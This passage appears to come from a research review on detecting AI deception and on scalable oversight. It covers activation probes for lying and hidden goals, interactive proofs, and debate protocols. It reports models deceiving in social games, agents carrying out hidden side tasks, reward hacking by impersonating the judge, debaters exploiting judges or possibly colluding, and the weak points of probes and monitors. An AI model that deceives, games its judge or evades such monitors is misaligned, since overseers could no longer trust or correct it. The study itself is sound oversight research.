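When the models got a question wrong, they often gave the answer to a lower-order question. People also found the questions hard, answering about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order ones correctly in a small test where they couldn't reread the stories.

These scores are consistent with the first section's finding that some models can reason through eight or more levels in a strategic game. Each level of that game repeats the same kind of calculation on the previous answer, whereas this task requires the model to keep track of which events each character saw and who knew they had seen them.

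Much of the difficulty is record-keeping, which ordinary software can do. In a study by You and colleagues, a model turned each story into a list of events, including who saw each event and who knew about it. A simple program then searched the list for the latest event that determined each layer of belief. With this help, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 76% of fourth-order and 90% of fifth-order questions about written stories, compared with 42% and 44% when it reasoned step by step alone. An AI model checking for deception could use the same method on a log, provided the log clearly shows who saw what.

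### Does depth predict success?

There is little evidence so far that deeper modelling makes a language model a better deceiver or detector. None of the large game studies measured how many layers their models could follow. Gemini 3 Flash, one model tested separately on both games and layers, did well on both sides in the Werewolf games of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, but answered only 17% of You and colleagues' fourth-order questions correctly. Success in Werewolf evidently doesn't require reliably following four layers. This fits the simulations by de Weerd and colleagues, in which the first two levels of theory of mind helped a lot and the third added little.

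Mittal's experiment gives weak evidence that some depth helps a deceiver. After each game, the model playing the Jester wrote down lessons for the next one. The deepest lessons compared how two groups would see the Jester, for example how to look like a werewolf without looking like someone trying to be voted out. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 learned this strategy, and its wins rose from 3 games in 10 to 7. Llama 3.3 70B's wins rose from 4 to 6 with simpler lessons. A difference of two wins in ten games could easily be chance.

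Mirakhor's results suggest that, for detectors, identifying the impostor and agreeing on a vote matter more. A model's rating as a crewmate had a correlation of 0.83 with how well its crewmates agreed on whom to vote for, slightly higher than its correlation with detection. Neither measure shows how many layers of belief the crewmates used.

### Reading a model's activations

A detector that can read a deceiver's internal state doesn't have to model what the deceiver thinks its listener believes. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A detector can read these with a probe, a small program that learns to classify them, for instance as belonging to a true or false statement.

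Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained a simple probe on Phi-4, using examples in which the model was told to be honest or dishonest. On the game Among Us, which was not in the probe's training data, its AUROC was 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. Another language model supplied the labels used to score the probe, and the deception label largely matched whether the player was an impostor. The probe may therefore have detected the impostor's role as well as its deception.

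Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a test that rules out clues in the text. They used two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had the goal and was lying. The researchers removed the models' reasoning, so the transcripts had the same form and the same denial. A detector that read only the transcript couldn't have told them apart, however many layers of belief it modelled. The probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

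To train this probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 conversations in which the text itself showed whether a statement was false. Many ended with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". They also tested probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their official one. After each action, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They then filled in "yes" and "no" as the agent's answer and compared the probe's scores for the two. The probe's AUROC was 0.987 in one set of tests and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' actions.

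The probes had weaknesses too. In the second set of tests, where the agents worked for longer, a general question produced too many false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. That requires some idea of what to look for. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that an earlier team found probes ineffective at detecting hidden goals. Most of the training conversations were artificial, and only 5.5% included the model's reasoning, so the probes might do worse in ordinary use. They also miss statements that are misleading but true.

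Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a problem when lies are rare. If 1% of denials are lies, only about 24% of the warnings from a probe with this accuracy are correct.

An overseer can use a probe only if it has access to the model's activations. A company has that access to its own models, but an AI agent negotiating with another company's agent usually doesn't have access to that agent's activations, so it must rely on what the other agent says and does.

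## Debate: checking claims without modelling the speaker

An advanced AI system may know more than anyone who could check its work, and a full check could take years. Since the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists have studied how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with far more. Their methods rely on asking questions and don't depend on what the speaker believes or wants.

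### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but the verifier will almost certainly reject a false one, whatever the prover does. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE this way (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*).

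A small example shows the main technique. Suppose a lamp is on if switch *x* or switch *y* is on. Three of the four settings light it, but the prover claims that all four do. With 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", the expression *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. The verifier takes three steps:

1. Ask for a formula that gives, for each value of *x*, the number of settings of *y* that light the lamp. The right answer is *x* + 1.
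2. Add the formula's values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The right formula gives 1 + 2 = 3, so a prover who claims 4 needs a false one, such as "2, whatever *x* is".
3. Pick a random whole number from 0 to 100 as *x*, and compare the prover's formula with the original expression, added up over *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. At *x* = 57, the expression gives 58 and the false formula gives 2.

Both formulas are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once. The lie therefore goes undetected for at most one of the 101 possible numbers, a probability of under 1%.

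Fifty switches have about 10^15 possible settings. For each switch, the verifier asks the prover for a formula, sets the switch to a random number, and makes the prover justify the resulting value in the next round. The verifier evaluates the original expression only once, at the end. If no switch is raised to a power above 20 and the verifier draws from a trillion numbers, a false claim passes with probability at most 50 × 20 / 10^12, or one in a billion.

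The method relies on the expression having a value even when a switch is set to 57, but human judgement has no such values. A rater can decide whether a contract clause is fair, but can't evaluate a clause that is "57 fair". Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult a black box, such as a human rater.

A single prover can still be enough if the conclusion doesn't depend on just a few judgements. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the black box's answers are wrong. To change a result that tolerates 5% wrong answers, a liar has to falsify more than that share. The chance that 100 random checks all miss the false answers is then below 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The full protocol also has to check that the prover asked the right questions. When a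 single wrong answer can change the result, the verifier might have to check every answer.

### Debate

Adding a second, opposing agent removes the need for robustness. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one wins only if the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

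One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice claims there are 19. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

| Range | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 48–63 |
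| 48–63 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 48–49 |
| 48–49 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 49 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 49 isn't prime. A debate about the primes below 2^50 (about 10^15) would take 50 rounds.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. A typical PSPACE problem asks whether a player can force a win in a game of limited length. Alice claims that the player can, and she chooses that player's moves while Bob chooses the replies. The judge then checks who won. If both play optimally, Alice wins exactly when her claim is true.

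Tracking who believes what after a series of partly private events is also in PSPACE, so debate can settle it too. In the log with 40 private messages, the agents' beliefs could involve about 1.1 trillion worlds. If Alice claims that Carol believes the job succeeded, Bob can refute her by naming one world where the job failed that Carol can't rule out. The overseer checks only that world. Nested beliefs take one round per layer. But debate gives no general way to certify that an agent has no plan to deceive, because that problem can be undecidable.

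### Limiting the honest side's work

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To pick the right half, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. Finding that out can take far more work than Alice needed to invent a number, and when it does, the liar has the advantage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In its simplest form, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater on either side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the work takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to *T* log *T*, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however large *T* is.

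The judge also reads very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob points to one gate. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to find the gate, one for its output and two for its inputs.

The 2023 paper also allows for human raters who disagree. Suppose an AI agent reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. The agent must state how likely a rater is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the opponent objects, raters judge that one study, and the agent wins if close to 75% agree. The required number of ratings depends on *K*, the most that the final answer's probability can change, in percentage points, when the probabilities of the raters' answers change by up to one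 point. The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows with *K*, but the protocol is impractical as written, because its constants require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even when *K* = 1.

Doubly-efficient debate also requires an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. For a large program, the agent would have to document why every part works. The halving method used for the primes avoids this because the debaters fill in details only where they disagree.

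### Flaws that neither side can find

Halving a claim repeatedly creates another problem. Suppose *x* is a 600-digit product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that *x* is prime. Both debaters can tell from a fast test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time.

Alice divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. Bob has to pick the false one, then the right tenth of that range, and so on for about 300 rounds. If he guesses, his chance of being right every time is about one in 10^300. He knows that Alice's argument has a flaw, but he can't show the judge where it is.

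This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she needs no more computing power than Bob. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments also arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

### Prover-estimator debate

Their solution changes who has to find the error. Bob, now called the estimator, only states how likely each claim is, and Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong:

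1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true. Alice's first reward is larger the more probable he considers her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. Alice then splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for every combination of them being true or false. These new probabilities determine whether she gains or loses her bet.
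4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the example, he assigns a probability of zero to Alice's claim that *x* is prime. He then states that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, so each range has a 90% chance of containing none. Alice knows no more than he does, so betting that 90% is too high or too low gains her nothing on average. Bob therefore wins if nobody can find the flaw, whereas Alice would have won under the old rules.

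An honest prover also needs protection, because Bob could reject a true conclusion by giving slightly low probabilities to many true subclaims. The protocol therefore requires stability. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's truth value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning the conclusion takes reversing a quarter of the favourable studies. Reversing a random quarter of them changes each study with probability at most 25% and changes the conclusion for certain, so ρ is 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 1,000, because one error breaks it.

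Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two guarantees. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a stable way to split the claim, she can secure a positive expected payoff against any Bob. If she is dishonest, some Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average payoff close to what her share of correct answers earns. Only the first guarantee requires a stable split, so an overseer using the protocol would reject some true arguments that lack one (false alarms) but would not reward false arguments on average.

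The guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions, so it allows an occasional successful lie. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method for constructing him requires knowing the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him. The bound on his work includes the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 33,000 for 5 subclaims and a billion for 10. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρ^*d* for *d* rounds, so five rounds take about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which a new definition of stability has since corrected.

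### What judges do in practice

The theorems assume that the judge gets the last small question right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whole debates on people and models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a little-known technology, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, so their scores aren't comparable with the models':

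| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

Debate corrected many people's mistakes, but they scored only 57.6%, not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of models didn't benefit this way; when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

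*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) likewise found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, even when they had strong prior beliefs.

Debate's advantage over a single adviser may come partly from how experiments compare the two. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that researchers in several earlier experiments assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the adviser defend its own answer to a coding or logic problem, and compared this with adding a critic that could agree or disagree. The critic raised the judges' macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. In those pairings, judges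 accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's statements instead of checking them. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect in any pairing, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique. This is consistent with the fitted results of Engels and colleagues, in which a judge 400 points weaker than the debaters did barely better than chance.

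In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak model judges did better in 10 of 12 conditions when two advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. But an overseer that suspects one adviser of deception can't count on that cooperation.

### Training against a judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether each final answer was right, and its verdict was the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the critic.

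With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak as training continued, instead of falling. This stability matters more than the two extra points because an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

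The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Human judges have similar weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. When one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or a strong first impression to sway them, verdicts shifted towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one model judge, so the average manipulation might have a smaller effect, although a debater trained to win would also keep the manipulations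 that work.

### Claims that debate can't settle

Debate can expose some deception that a truth check misses. If the salesman praises the wheels to distract from the engine, an opponent who gains by defeating him has a reason to bring up the engine. The judge doesn't need to guess what the salesman is hiding if the opponent knows about the engine and the judge can have it inspected.

Other claims can't be checked because there is no evidence to inspect. Irving and colleagues note that two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. An agent's account of its own intentions often has the same problem. Many judgements about policy or taste also don't break down into small steps with clear answers. Kenton and colleagues found their gains in mathematics, which is unusually easy to check.

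Debate also depends on the two agents being real opponents. Chen and colleagues doubt three assumptions: that the agents have the right incentives, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. The agents' rewards within a debate are opposed, but two copies of a model might both gain something outside it if the judge believes a lie. There is little direct evidence on such collusion. When Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the judge, it sometimes accepted plainly flawed mathematics early in training. Later, with a weakened judge, it invented errors instead, although the other player's accuracy still improved. Kenton and colleagues didn't test agents that had learned a shared goal.

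The judge's accuracy also depends on what debaters are trained to optimise. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives an example in which the judge may still make many mistakes when debaters minimise their worst-case losses, but makes few when they minimise regret, which is roughly how much worse they do than they could have done.

Even a reliable verdict establishes only whether the answer is correct, not whether the speaker is honest. A wrong answer may be an honest mistake, and a right one may come from an agent that would deceive if it could. Kenton and colleagues also instructed the model that solved the problems to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, which is good for anyone who needs the solutions, but an overseer reading them could no longer distinguish this model from one without the instruction. Examining the agent itself has limits too, because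 under standard cryptographic assumptions an agent can have hidden behaviours that no efficient examiner can find.
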